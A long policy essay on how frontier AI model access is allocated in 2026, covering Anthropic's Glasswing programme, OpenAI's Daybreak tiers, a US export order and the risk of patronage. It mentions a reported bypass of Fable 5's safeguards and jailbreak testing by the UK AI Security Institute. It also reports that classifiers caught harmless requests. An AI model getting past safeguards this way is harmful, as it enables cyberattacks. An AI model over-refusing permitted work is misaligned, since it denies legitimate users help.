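# Who Gets Advanced AI: Access Policy in Democratic States and the Risk of Corporate Patronage

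## What model access is, and when allocating it becomes patronage

A frontier model is an AI model whose abilities match or exceed the best available at the time, and model access is permission to use one. Until recently, access raised few political questions because the leading American developers sold their best models to almost anyone who could pay. In April 2026, one of them, Anthropic, restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, to a consortium in a programme named Project Glasswing. The think tank ORF Middle East put the consortium at roughly fifty organisations. By the end of June, OpenAI was offering a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Hospitals, banks, software companies and foreign governments all want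 access to such models, so whoever chooses the recipients can use that power to serve the public or to favour friends.

### Why something that copies freely can be scarce

A trained model is a very large file of numbers that costs almost nothing to copy. But users of most frontier models never receive the file. They send requests over the internet to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and those computers send back answers. Access can be limited because of misuse risk, because computing capacity is scarce, or because someone with authority over the computers has decided to refuse. Public statements tend to combine these reasons, although they justify quite different kinds of rationing.

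One reason developers restrict access is to prevent misuse. In June 2026 Anthropic launched two products built on the same model. The public got Claude Fable 5, which comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those filters lifted. The ability to find a hole in a hospital's network is equally useful to someone repairing it and someone extorting the hospital, so the developer tries to check who is asking. The filters also affect honest users. Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but acknowledged that they caught harmless requests and that most biology and chemistry questions went to the weaker model. The two levels of access remained in the November release. According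 to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

Misuse risk is a good reason to turn away dangerous applicants but a weaker reason to cap the number of safe ones. Still, every extra user adds an account that a thief could take over, so a cautious developer may keep the list short for a while.

Limited computing capacity can justify a cap on access, but it doesn't determine who should be admitted. In a May 2026 essay, Leicht called the provision of frontier access a zero-sum game. Microsoft could sell another software licence at almost no cost, whereas each additional user of a frontier model takes processor time that someone else wanted. The plan Anthropic announced at its June launch fits this description. Business customers who paid by use would have full access to Fable 5 from the first day,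 but subscribers would have it within their plans for only two weeks, after which they would need to buy credits until capacity allowed more. A government order interrupted the plan three days later, for reasons unrelated to capacity. "Zero-sum" is about right for any given week but too strong for a year. Between June and November, Anthropic cut the price of this class of model from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text), which suggests that supply was not fixed.

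Developers mostly ration computing power by price, so no official has to choose who gets it. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 study of how to give cyber defenders an edge, recommends that developers steer computing power and usage limits towards critical defenders. This is reasonable, since an advertising firm can easily outbid a water utility.

The third source of scarcity is control. A provider that hosts a model can monitor, limit or cut off any user at any time, and a government with legal power over the provider can make it do so. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) contrasts hosted models with fighter aircraft, which stay largely as they were when delivered. An export control is a legal power to forbid or license the transfer of technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. In June 2026, the US government used one to bar foreigners from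 two Anthropic models for 18 days, even though the computers could have served them.

Little of this applies to open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run them without permission. Nobody can recall a published copy, so power over access lasts only while hosted models remain more capable than open ones.

### The forms of access

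Researchers have usually classified access by how much of the model the developer releases. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises two standard schemes. Solaiman's gradient runs from fully closed models through hosted services to downloadable weights and full openness. In Shevlane's "structured access", the developer offers capabilities through a controlled interface so that it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke permission. For studying allocation, it is more useful to ask what one recipient gets that another does not.

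Public release gives the same access to everyone who pays and accepts the terms. The developer grants that access and can alter or withdraw it. In the United States, developers need no general licence to release a model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly declines to authorise such a requirement. The export control imposed ten days later showed that the government could still stop a released model.

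Early access gives some users the public model sooner, an advantage that ends on release day. A few weeks can let defenders patch systems before attackers get the same tool, or let a software vendor build a product before its competitors can. The developer grants this access, increasingly with government involvement. Under the executive order, a developer can voluntarily give the federal government access to a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold, for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. It can then work with the government to select "trusted partners" to receive access next. Companies, the US government and the G7 all use the phrase "trusted partner", but for different lists.

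A vetted user who gets access with fewer safeguards works with a model that refuses less, and keeps that advantage for as long as the permission lasts. OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks on the user's own systems. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and one specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval on top of Red. OpenAI decides who gets access and can revoke it. Anthropic reviews every applicant for its least restricted cyber tier together with the US government.

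Another kind of access, for testing, lets outsiders look for faults in the model itself. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public bounty had produced no universal method of defeating its safeguards in more than 1,000 hours of attempts, yet the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first session. This shows why outside testers are useful, and why a developer might prefer to choose them itself. Developers mostly do choose them, by invitation. The main exception is the European Union. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, notes that the EU's AI Office has a published statutory power to demand access for evaluation, although the accompanying code of practice asks for "appropriate access" without defining it. Giving testers deep access also creates risks, including theft of the model and tampering with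 it, which RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* tries to classify.

### Qualification and selection

The two basic ways to fill the places are qualification, in which everyone who meets published conditions gets in, and selection, in which an official or a company picks from the candidates.

The closest thing to qualification at the frontier is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in October 2026. It has three tiers. For Defense Access, an organisation verifies its identity, describes its security work and attests to a few controls on its accounts, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. For Red Team Access, which is for people who attack systems with the owner's consent, a testing firm provides evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm with neither can instead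 show a year-old business registration, two certified testers and a sample of recent work, among other things. This alternative matters because criteria that only established companies can meet would protect those companies as surely as a hand-picked list.

Even so, Anthropic's programme combines published criteria with discretion. Anthropic warns that matching the listed evidence does not guarantee approval, and it publishes no target time for the top tier, Specialized Access. OpenAI leaves more to discretion. One factor it weighs for Daybreak is the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem, which a reviewer could interpret in almost any way. OpenAI does state that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access.

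### Patronage and legitimate selectivity

Patronage means giving out a public benefit for loyalty, payment or political advantage rather than for its official purpose. A company that gives its biggest customer an early look at its own product is doing ordinary business, but the benefit becomes public when officials choose or approve the recipients, or when state power keeps others out.

Selection alone does not amount to patronage. A government that wants to protect as many people as possible in a month may sensibly begin with a few dozen large infrastructure firms, because a flaw in a widely used operating system or a large cloud service exposes millions of people. Qualification does not rule out patronage either, even when the rules are public and the same for every applicant. An official can privately phone one company, then publish a call for applications that stays open for only four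 days and requires a certificate that only this company holds.

Suppose a government can choose which organisations receive a new model a month before release. The stated purpose is to fix weaknesses in services that people depend on. A rural hospital, a large bank and a start-up whose founder gave money to the governing party all apply.

The bank is the easy choice because its security team could use the model immediately and its failure would hurt many customers. The hospital needs the model more but may have nobody to operate it. Executive Order 14409 names rural hospitals among the operators that agencies should help to get cyber tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", but that does little for a hospital without staff to use them. A contractor could operate the model for it. Anthropic lets approved firms apply to run the model on a customer's behalf and hand over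 only the finished work, and *Asymmetry by Design* recommends this kind of intermediary. If the government overlooks contractors and admits only organisations with security teams, the hospital loses out. The scheme would then be badly designed, but it would not be patronage, because no one would have granted access as a favour.

The start-up's donation does not by itself show that admitting it is patronage. If the company makes a scanning tool that two hundred small hospitals already use, admitting it serves the purpose better than admitting the bank, and officials who barred it over its founder's politics would also be letting politics decide access. It is patronage if the start-up gets in because of the gift, while a similar firm without one is refused. The letter of approval reads the same in both cases, and outsiders cannot observe the motive behind it, but they can check whether officials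 wrote down a purpose and criteria beforehand and whether the refusals fit them.

### Five questions for every case

RUSI asks who sets the tiers in tiered access, what published criteria they use, and what recourse excluded parties have. It also matters what the access is for and who is excluded, since officials can follow an orderly procedure without helping anyone who needs it.

- Who decides? The organisation that sends the approval may not be the one that made the choice. In July 2026 The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that the partner lists of Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval. A White House official replied that the government gives no approvals for AI releases.
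- For what stated purpose? It has to be specific enough that an allocation could fail it. The executive order gives two purposes for early access in a single clause. One is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which an auditor could check recipient by recipient. The other is to "promote secure innovation", which would cover nearly any technology company in the country.
- By what published criteria? The order contains none for choosing trusted partners.
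- Who is left out? The answer includes people who never applied. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. And organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), which suggests that those with no lobbyist started some way back.
- What recourse do they have? The executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Anthropic lets a refused applicant try again after seven days, with the same company judging.

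Applicants who are refused access may have little recourse. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing the identity check for the programme that became Daybreak and then repeatedly failing verification, although Anthropic had verified him at once and OpenAI had approved a colleague on his team. He suspected a software fault. This is one anonymous account, and he may have been wrong about the cause, but OpenAI's support staff did reply that they could neither override nor explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI has since begun to let some applicants try again, but its support staff still cannot reverse a refusal or describe the checks behind it.

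### Allies and partners

Countries face the same questions as hospitals and banks. The allied governments discussed here are those of Britain, Japan, Australia, and the European states in NATO and the EU, all democracies that rely on the United States for much of their security and on American companies for frontier models. Chicago Policy Review predicts that Japan, Britain, Australia and a smaller group of European states will bargain for better models, shorter delays and guarantees against sudden withdrawal. It argues that Washington should explain to them what determines their level of access and when it can end.

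"Partner" is a broader term than "ally", and partner lists can include governments that voters cannot remove. The Gulf monarchies are the clearest example. They have the capital and cheap energy that American AI companies need to build data centres, which gives them something to trade that many democracies lack. Whether giving them access in return for investment is patronage depends on what the investment does. Money that builds computing capacity relieves one of the shortages that made rationing necessary, and a government could defend the exchange openly on that ground. Conditions such as common security standards, incident reporting and limits on transferring the technology also address a real risk, whoever governs the country. Access given in return for an unrelated trade concession, or a contract for a well-connected firm, has neither justification.

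## How AI companies chose their own early users

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with members it had chosen itself. It had found that its general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks that the software's own makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

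OpenAI had already released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse. In 2026, Anthropic feared misuse too, and it also thought it had limited time because it expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. It had not yet built filters that could stop attackers without also stopping defenders. It therefore kept the model from the public and let people who maintain important software use it first.

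### The terms of membership

The launch announcement named eleven organisations besides Anthropic. It also mentioned, without naming them, more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

Together they received up to $100 million in usage credits. An even split among about fifty organisations would give each up to $2 million, though the announcement included no breakdown. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups, including $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation, which was also a launch partner.

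Members accepted light duties, agreeing to use the model for defensive work and to share what they learned with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic's obligation was firmer. It agreed to report publicly within 90 days, and it published its first results after 45.

Maintainers of open-source projects could apply for access through a separate programme, but the announcement included no application form or criteria for anyone else. This helps explain why organisations spent the spring lobbying.

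### Who the members were

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors with little presence in the first group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) came close to stating a selection criterion. It said that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

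Some names became public anyway. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing TechCrunch, relayed a Financial Times list of 14 countries, all friendly to the United States, including France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited the same newspaper's report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been admitted after European requests to join. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion*, again citing unconfirmed reports, added three South Korean companies and the American identity-management firm Okta. In August, Payward (2026), the parent company of the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, announced that it had joined, following a US government decision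 to allow operators of critical infrastructure to use the newer Mythos 5.

| Type of member | Named at launch | Named later |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud, software, device and chip firms | Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia | none |
| American security and network firms | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | Cloudflare; Okta (reported) |
| Banks and other finance | JPMorganChase | Payward |
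| Non-profits and firms they own | Linux Foundation | Mozilla |
| Foreign companies | none | Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom (all reported) |
| Public bodies | none | NATO, ENISA (both reported) |

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, described Glasswing as limiting the model to a few major technology companies. That is a fair description of the members named at launch, but it leaves out the 40 or so unnamed ones. The table lists no hospital or water company, although Anthropic says it admitted organisations from both sectors. Their public purpose would be the easiest to defend of any members'.

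### OpenAI's verification scheme

OpenAI had started two months earlier, in February, with a pilot that its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes as a framework based on identity and trust. People who verified their identity met fewer refusals when they asked for help with security work. Teams that wanted a more permissive model could express interest in an invite-only programme.

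A week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its trusted access scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised objective criteria and increasingly automated checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this wider access with the roughly 40 organisations getting Mythos Preview. The comparison slightly overstates OpenAI's openness, because most of those thousands would get existing models with fewer refusals, and the specialised GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

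OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the access levels using one published flaw in web software. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack. For a verified user, the same model wrote the attack and a practice server to test it on, but refused to aim it at a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking live targets and tested it on the practice server. OpenAI had trained this version to accept more of these requests, not to be much more skilled.

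On 11 May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider cybersecurity initiative that now includes Trusted Access as its Blue and Red tiers. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* called Daybreak the company's answer to Mythos.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out several checks for organisations. The owner of the organisation's account applies for Blue, and Persona, an identity-checking service, may then ask for proof that the business is real. So far this is qualification, since any genuine business can pass. OpenAI then runs "internal eligibility and suitability checks". This step is closer to selection, because OpenAI does not publish what makes an applicant suitable. For Red, the guide tells the owner to contact the organisation's OpenAI account representative. A purchase does not guarantee access, but an organisation that is already a large customer presumably knows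 its representative.

Other parts of Daybreak rely almost entirely on either qualification or OpenAI's discretion. In September OpenAI promised to approve every verified government entity for Blue at half the commercial price, one of the industry's clearest cases of access by qualification. A security company that wants to become a Daybreak partner submits a form, and OpenAI gets in touch if it considers the company a good fit.

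In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water systems, grid operators, local governments, community banks and others with small security budgets. These priorities fit the rural hospital's problem much better than a list of large vendors does. But OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that submitting the form guarantees neither eligibility nor funding, so matching the published priorities does not entitle an organisation to support.

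### What early access was worth

How much an excluded organisation lost depends on how good the model was at each task. In June, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The paper distinguishes finding a weakness in software from exploiting it, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack.

The evidence on exploiting vulnerabilities is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

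It is harder to judge how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But members had just received a large sum in free credits and had a good reason to search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times what it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. That comparison has the same weakness unless the two searches cost about the same.

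The best counter-example is curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data. Other AI tools had already scanned it, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the new model did better than earlier tools, and Gizmodo quotes him calling the affair an "amazingly successful marketing stunt". Results from one very clean program cannot show how the model would do on neglected code, where most of the danger probably lies. Still, Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, both of which save scarce staff time.

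The jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws is a good reason to keep such a model away from strangers. The smaller gain in finding flaws suggests that excluded organisations lost less than they feared, provided they could pay to run a public model and had people to act on the results. Anthropic's business customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to the company's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026).

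Volunteers had a harder time fixing flaws. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious ones to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, which included flaws of every severity, counted 97 patched out of 1,596. These counts came early, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but some had already asked Anthropic to slow its reporting because they were short of people to write and check repairs. In August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, paid in Claude credits. The credits may help maintainers automate some of the patching, but can't be used to pay wages.

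### Customers, investors and suppliers

The case for starting with large technology firms is strong. When Microsoft or Apple repairs its operating system, everyone who installs the update is protected, including hospitals without a security team. These firms own their code, so they can fix what they find without waiting for a volunteer. Someone who wanted to protect as many people as possible within a few months, and gave no thought to Anthropic's finances, would choose many of the same firms.

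The problem with Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners is that at least four of the eleven outside launch partners had a financial interest in the company. Amazon and Google were already large investors, and Microsoft and Nvidia had announced in November 2025 that they would invest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their clouds, and Glasswing members could use Mythos Preview that way. Anthropic also had reason to want well-known partners. RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* reported that the company had recently filed confidentially for a stock-market listing when it announced the June expansion.

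The launch list does not suggest that these ties decided who got access. All four investors on it have critical software, and together they supply operating systems, a leading browser, much of the world's cloud computing and the chips that run most AI. The list also includes obvious candidates with no stake in Anthropic, such as Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. Google and Microsoft also develop their own AI models, and CX Today describes Microsoft as competing directly with Anthropic in business AI. A company has little reason to favour a competitor by giving it its strongest model, though it has more reason when the competitor is also a shareholder.

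Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare are all in Glasswing, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) also lists them as partners. Because two competitors picked the same security firms, the firms' importance is a more likely explanation than a private favour from either developer. The overlap is weaker evidence of public purpose, because both developers also want big security vendors to bring their models to customers.

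The objection mostly fails against the names published at launch, but it remains open for everyone else, because most members are unnamed and Anthropic has published no refusals. A favour would be easiest to hide among applicants of middling importance. Payward is the sort of case an auditor might pick. A break-in at a cryptocurrency exchange could ruin its customers, but it is hard to see how it would affect 100 million people. Anthropic applied that figure only to most members, which hardly makes it a rule, and Payward joined later, so its admission breaks no stated rule.

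### The programmes in late 2026

| Question | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access and Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Anthropic, working with the US government on additions | OpenAI, after an outside service checks identity |
| For what stated purpose? | Repair critical software before attackers have similar models | Equip as many legitimate defenders as possible |
| By what published criteria? | Harm from an attack on the member's code, with no published cut-off | Identity and business checks, then undisclosed suitability checks |
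| Who is left out? | Small operators without widely used code, unless they are chosen as infrastructure providers | Individuals, from Red; organisations that OpenAI finds unsuitable |
| What recourse do they have? | None announced | Some can reapply, but support staff cannot change the result |

Recourse matters even to people who already have access. OpenAI admitted that an error had cut some users off from Daybreak Blue. It told those it asked to verify again that it would judge them by current requirements and that they were not guaranteed to regain access. In a forum thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user said he lost access this way after having it for more than a month. He reapplied as instructed, and the system found him ineligible. His account is anonymous and one-sided, but it fits OpenAI's warning.

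Anthropic has since moved towards letting users qualify for access. On 6 October it opened Mythos models to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program. An independent researcher with a paid plan can now apply for the lowest tier using a passport and a selfie. In April, Anthropic had given only about fifty organisations access to a model of this kind. Anthropic also published reasons it might refuse an applicant. It considers whether a government could force the applicant to hand over access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI, by contrast, counts defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users.

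Glasswing's members move into the top tier, Specialized Access, without new approval for current models. According to Anthropic, a newcomer must show that it is authorised to test systemically important infrastructure and explain what it cannot do in the tier below. It must then wait for the joint review with the US government. A bank that Anthropic picked in April can therefore skip a review that an equally important bank must pass in December.

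OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September, far more than Glasswing ever accepted. But its easier tier, Blue, has lost some of its value. According to OpenAI, Blue users of its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, face the same safeguards as the public, and only organisations approved for Red get fewer refusals. A town council that qualifies automatically for Blue gets half-price access, but it faces the same refusals as the public when it asks the newest model for help with security work.

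## The US order that cut off foreign users in June 2026

Anthropic could choose who used its models only while the US government allowed it. On 9 June 2026, it launched Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected defenders. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give either model to any foreign national without a licence. Within hours, it withdrew both models from all customers worldwide.

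### Eighteen days

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of a copy it had seen. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American customers could lawfully have kept access to both models, but Anthropic could not separate American from foreign users at short notice, so it cut off everyone. LBC reported that the company asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's older models stayed available.

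Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a problem, and that it understood someone had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and argued that the software flaws found in it were minor, already known, and ones other public models could also find.

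David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave a much more alarming account, which Rozenshtein summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a bypass that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which had little commercial reason to exaggerate because it was an investor in Anthropic. Its involvement makes it more likely that the concern was sincere, but not that the flaw was as serious as Sacks said.

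Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, while Lutnick was travelling to the G7 summit in France. On 23 June Legion, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Three days later Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and institutions, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

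On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security problems.

Lutnick described the reversal in two ways. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the official wording, which refers to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. But Fortune (2026) reported that he also wrote of working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. A company can produce evidence about diversion, but alignment with US interests could mean either that the model is secure or that its maker is cooperative, and only security is a proper ground for an export decision.

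The withdrawal removed the licence requirement, but Commerce did not have to give up the authority it had claimed. Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. No court had ruled on the order by then, so Commerce remains free to send a similar letter to any American developer and defend it on the same grounds.

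### How using a model came to count as an export

American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled blueprints to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to China, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the destination is the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so an Anthropic researcher with a green card could keep working on Fable 5 after 12 June, but one on a work visa could not.

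The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules under a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act. BIS usually has to consult the public before making a rule, which could give a foreign buyer months to stock up. The regulations therefore let it tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without a prior hearing. The company can then apply for a licence, but it must apply to the department that imposed the restriction. Just Security notes that the government does not publish these "is informed" letters, and that they have typically concerned dealings with specific parties who might be involved in weapons of mass destruction. BIS has also used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

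There is a good case for acting this way in an emergency. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials believed a bypass could give foreigners cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. An attacker needs only brief access to a model to do damage, and Commerce could reverse a mistaken suspension within days.

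But the letter's legal grounds were much narrower than the ban. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about such users, but it found no precedent for using that concern to require licences for every foreigner.

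A more basic difficulty is that users of Fable 5 receive its answers, not the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if existing law covered it.

Commerce's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival laboratory trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Access then gives away part of the technology if enough answers can reproduce it. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may well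 be the more practical method of copying. Even so, distillation is a reason to restrict customers of any nationality who send suspicious volumes of questions, and it does not explain why a single Canadian paralegal needed a licence.

Rozenshtein suggests another legal basis, that some of the model's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. He thinks this makes the government's authority at least plausible. A ban on all foreign access would still depend on whether Anthropic's filters stopped such answers, which the two sides disputed. The letter also named the models rather than any category of answer.

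### Who got Mythos 5 back first

The second letter, of 26 June, waived the licence requirement for entities named in "Annex A" and for their foreign employees, according to the text quoted by Tech Policy Press. Access now depended on whether an organisation was listed rather than on a user's nationality. A French engineer at a listed American power company could use Mythos 5 again, but a French power company could not unless it was also listed. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations. The waiver did not restore access for unlisted American firms with only American staff, which had never needed a licence but had lost access in the shutdown.

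Restoring Mythos 5 first made sense, even though it is the less restricted model, because the reported flaw was in the safeguards that stop Fable 5's public users from using its hacking abilities. Mythos 5 users already had permission to use more of those abilities, so bypassing the filters gave them little extra. A short list of known organisations is also easier to monitor than the general public.

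Anthropic said the recipients "operate and defend critical infrastructure", which is a legitimate public purpose and a sensible place to start. But the category is wide, and it later included the cryptocurrency firm Payward. DW described the June recipients as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. A water company and a firm that sells it security software have different claims to early access, and outsiders cannot tell how many of each were on the list.

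Neither Commerce nor Anthropic has published Annex A, the criteria for inclusion or the names of anyone who asked and was refused. It is unclear who drew up the list. The quickest method would have been to start from organisations that already had Mythos 5. If that happened, Anthropic's earlier choices became government policy without anyone having to justify them. If officials added or removed names, an auditor should first ask for a record of their reasons.

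There is no evidence that any firm got onto the list as a favour. Being on it also gave firms little advantage, because the controls on everyone else ended four days later. But nobody outside the negotiations could have known that on 26 June, and a security vendor that expected its rivals to be without the model for months would have had a strong reason to lobby for a place. Also on 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government, so two developers were now releasing their strongest models first to users known to officials.

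Foreign governments and companies had no comparable way to regain access. The American government's duty to protect American infrastructure justifies putting that infrastructure first, but this does little to protect an ally whose hospitals use the same software. The episode gave allied leaders at the G7 a reason to seek firmer guarantees, and it undercut the administration's effort to sell American AI abroad.

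### The earlier dispute with the Pentagon

The administration had already tried to exclude Anthropic from government business, so many people suspected that the June order was a punishment. The fullest account of the earlier dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough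 for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in mass surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

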